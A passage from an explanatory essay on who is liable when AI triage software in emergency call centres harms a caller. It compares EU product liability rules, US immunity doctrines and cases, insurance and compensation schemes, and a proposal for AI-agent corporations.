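The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties. Each country decides whether to fine its public authorities. The fines do not go to the injured, so a caller seeking damages has to use other laws.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for negligence claims. The directive would have let courts order companies and authorities to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who sues a city or ambulance company for negligence therefore still depends on national law.

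Claims against the software's developer will be easier. The new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product and makes the developer liable for a defect even if the developer was careful. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm such as an injury, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

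Because proving this about a neural network is hard, the directive helps the claimant in several ways:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the developer withholds that evidence, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, it is enough to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely.

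The developer can try to rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may restrict this defence.

The court considers whether a product continues to learn after its sale, and the developer remains liable for defects in updates it controls. Matthias's responsibility gap therefore matters much less in practice, because a developer can owe compensation for an error it could not have predicted.

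The new directive will apply a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties do. During that year, claimants will be able to sue under the directive, but they will not be able to cite a breach of those duties. For older systems in public use, this gap could last until August 2030.

### What protects an American caller?

The main federal rules on government AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under these rules, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, and AI used in the safety-critical functions of emergency services is presumed to qualify. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices for high-impact AI, including tests before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that cannot comply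 must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

These practices resemble the EU's, but the memorandum binds only federal agencies. Cities and counties run most 911 centres, and they do not have to follow it. The memorandum also gives an injured person no right to damages.

State rules on dispatch mostly apply to people; several states, for instance, require call-takers to train in giving CPR instructions by telephone. Newer AI laws often don't cover software that assists a call-taker. Since January 2026, Texas has required government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. This would cover an AI voice on a non-emergency line but probably not a prompt on a dispatcher's screen, because the caller is talking to a human. Local rules can cover more, though Seattle never applied its surveillance ordinance to its 911 prompts.

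Even when an emergency service was careless, the law may protect it from a lawsuit. The protection varies greatly between states.

| State | What a caller must generally show to hold a public 911 service liable |
|---|---|
| Texas | That an employee's action broke a statute or ordinance, and that the claim fits the state's limited waiver of immunity |
| California | Bad faith or gross negligence, which is far worse than an ordinary mistake |
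| New York | A special duty to this caller, usually created by a promise on which the caller relied |
| Washington | Ordinary negligence, once the city has undertaken to respond |

New York's rule still allows some claims. In *DeLong v. County of Erie* (1983), a woman called 911 about a burglar, and the call-taker promised help "right away" but recorded the wrong address. The burglar killed her. The state's highest court upheld damages because she had relied on the promise. If software diverts a caller to a nurse, the caller may have received no such promise.

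Washington's supreme court went further in *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023). A woman called 911 because her husband was having a heart attack. She gave the correct address, but the crew went to another building. The court allowed the couple to sue the city for ordinary negligence. A caller whom a dispatcher carelessly diverts may therefore have a better claim in Seattle than in Texas.

Some protection is justified because dispatchers have to decide quickly with little information, and a city that pays large damages has less money for ambulances. These reasons are much weaker for a decision to buy software, which officials can consider for months. Yet many states grant separate immunity for policy decisions, so a court may examine a dispatcher's eight-second decision but refuse to examine the purchase. The law then creates a "moral crumple zone", in which the dispatcher takes the blame for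 a system that others chose.

### One claim against three defendants

Suppose a man calls an ambulance two hours after his speech starts to slur. A private contractor runs the city's call centre, using software it installed in January 2027. The software labels the call low priority, the call-taker accepts the label, and the ambulance arrives three hours later. He has had a stroke, and it is now too late for the clot-dissolving drug that doctors usually give within four and a half hours. He can no longer speak or work. His losses come to 2 million euros or dollars, and he sues the city, the contractor and the software company.

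In an EU country, his best claim is against the software company. The new directive applies because the company put its software on the market after 9 December 2026. He would have to prove a defect, for example by showing that the software missed slurred speech far more often than a reasonable test would allow. A wrong label is not enough, since even good triage software makes some mistakes. A court could order the company to disclose its test results. He could not rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties, because they do not yet apply to this software.

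He must prove that the contractor was at fault, perhaps by showing that it gave its call-takers no time to check labels. His claim against the city depends on national law. French courts, for example, have held public emergency medical services liable for ordinary fault since 1997, when they stopped requiring gross fault. Both claims could stall without the help with evidence that the withdrawn directive would have given him.

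In the United States, he may lose against the city before anyone examines the software. In New York, he would generally have to notify the city of his claim within 90 days, and he may not know by then that software labelled his call. The contractor may share the city's protection, depending on the state. If it does not, he has to prove negligence, and the contractor can reply that it followed the software. Pamela Hogan's estate received a settlement from a contractor, which suggests that a claim against a contractor can succeed.

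The software company could argue that it sold a service or information, and that strict product liability covers only products. American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, the maker of a chatbot app. The software company would also argue that the call-taker's decision caused the delay.

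If his claim survives these objections, American procedure may help him more than European procedure would. His lawyers can demand internal emails and question engineers under oath, and they may work for a share of the damages, so he would not have to pay them in advance.

His claim can fail on causation in either system. Suppose he would have had a 40% chance of recovering with prompt treatment, and the delay reduced this to 15%. Under the usual rule, he must show that he would probably have recovered if treated promptly, which he cannot do because that chance was below 50%. Some courts instead compensate for the lost chance itself, here 25 percentage points, so he would receive a quarter of his losses, or 500,000. Courts in France and Washington State accept such claims, but Texas courts do not and German courts generally do not.

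### Which system of payment works best?

| Approach | Who pays | What the injured person must prove | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | Carelessness, harm and causation | To take precautions that a court will recognise |
| Strict product liability | The developer | A defect, harm and causation | To remove defects, or to raise prices or leave the market |
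| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, funded by premiums | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | To take precautions, if safer customers pay less |
| Compensation fund | Taxpayers or companies that pay a levy | An injury that the fund covers | Weak, unless payments reflect each company's safety record |

Injured people's chances of winning in court may matter more than which liability rule a country chooses. Suppose a developer's defective software causes ten deaths a year, and each family could claim $5 million. Extra testing would cost $8 million and prevent four of the deaths, saving $20 million in damages if every family wins. The developer would then save money by testing under either negligence or strict liability. But if only one family in five wins, testing saves $4 million in damages, and the developer has a financial reason to skip it. The developer would gain from testing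 only if more than two families in five won.

The two rules differ over the six deaths that testing would not prevent. A careful developer pays nothing for them under negligence but pays for all of them under strict liability. Strict liability is better for the families, though it may drive a useful product off the market. A city has to compare that risk with how many patients the product saves.

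Insurance ensures there is money to compensate victims. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission did not adopt the scheme, and the new Product Liability Directive does not require insurance. An insurer could also demand tests before covering triage software, but it would have to set its first premiums with very little data on past claims.

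New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays for treatment and part of lost earnings without anyone having to prove fault. In return, people generally cannot sue for compensation for injuries it covers. The scheme can cover injuries caused by a failure to treat someone in time, but it excludes harm caused wholly or substantially by the patient's underlying condition, and harm due solely to a decision about allocating resources. Both exclusions could apply to the man with the stroke, since the stroke caused his disability and the software decided who would get an ambulance first.

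In New Zealand, a separate official, the Health and Disability Commissioner, can investigate complaints about care and provide an explanation, which people don't get from a no-fault payment.

For emergency software, the most sensible combination seems to be strict liability for the developer, negligence claims against cities and contractors, and compulsory insurance for the private companies. A fund could quickly pay people who were harmed and recover its costs from whoever was liable. No country has tested this arrangement for dispatch software, and it would still require proof that the software or someone's conduct contributed to the harm.

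### Should an AI agent have its own corporation?

All these rules depend on the claimant being able to find out which company's system caused the harm. This may become difficult if one AI agent transcribes a call, another translates it, a third ranks it, and each belongs to a different company. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal entity for such agents, the "algorithmic corporation" or "A-corp".

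AI agents would run an A-corp, but identifiable humans would own it. It could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. Each of its legally valid actions would carry a secure digital certificate, so an investigator could trace the action to the A-corp and then its owners. The A-corp would pay damages from its own resources. Its owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

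Arbel and colleagues think an A-corp would also influence how its agents behave. Agents need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and an A-corp that pays damages loses both. Its agents would therefore take precautions and give control only to agents that share their goals. Badly run A-corps would run out of resources and disappear. Like a fine, the threat of losing resources could influence only agents that plan ahead. Selecting a dispatch system this way would also be dangerous, because patients would suffer before the badly run A-corps failed.

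One objection is that owners could put very little money into an A-corp. Suppose an A-corp holds $100,000 and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million injury. A precaution costing $5,000 a year would remove this risk, and it is worthwhile because the expected harm is $20,000 a year. But the A-corp can lose at most $100,000, so its own expected loss is only $1,000 a year, and it saves money by doing nothing. If the injury occurs, the victim recovers 5% of the damages unless the owners are liable too.

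In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi alleged that its owner had divided a taxi business among ten corporations. Each had two cabs and only the minimum insurance, $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make the owner personally liable. A software company could similarly create a separate A-corp for every city it serves.

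Holding the owners responsible is a partial answer, but the victim would have to show what the owners could reasonably have prevented, which brings back the difficulties of a negligence claim. Compulsory insurance is a better answer. If every A-corp that handled emergency calls had to carry $10 million of cover, victims could recover their losses, and the insurer would have a reason to demand precautions. But lawmakers could require the same insurance of ordinary companies.

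Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would make an agent's owner ultimately responsible for it. He argues that responsibility passes along the chain of services to those who choose to rely on them, because each recipient can refuse a service. This is simpler than creating a new kind of corporation. But in an emergency, it could place most of the responsibility on the city, which may know least about how the software works and may be immune from lawsuits. Burgess also makes the end user finally responsible for using the whole chain, which would be unfair to a 911 caller, who does not choose the software.

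The certificate is the most useful part of the A-corp proposal for emergency services. A city could require every agent that handles a call to sign what it did, and every supplier to name a responsible company and prove that it is insured. These requirements would meet List's condition that someone take on full responsibility beforehand, and the city could write them into its next contract without waiting for a new law.
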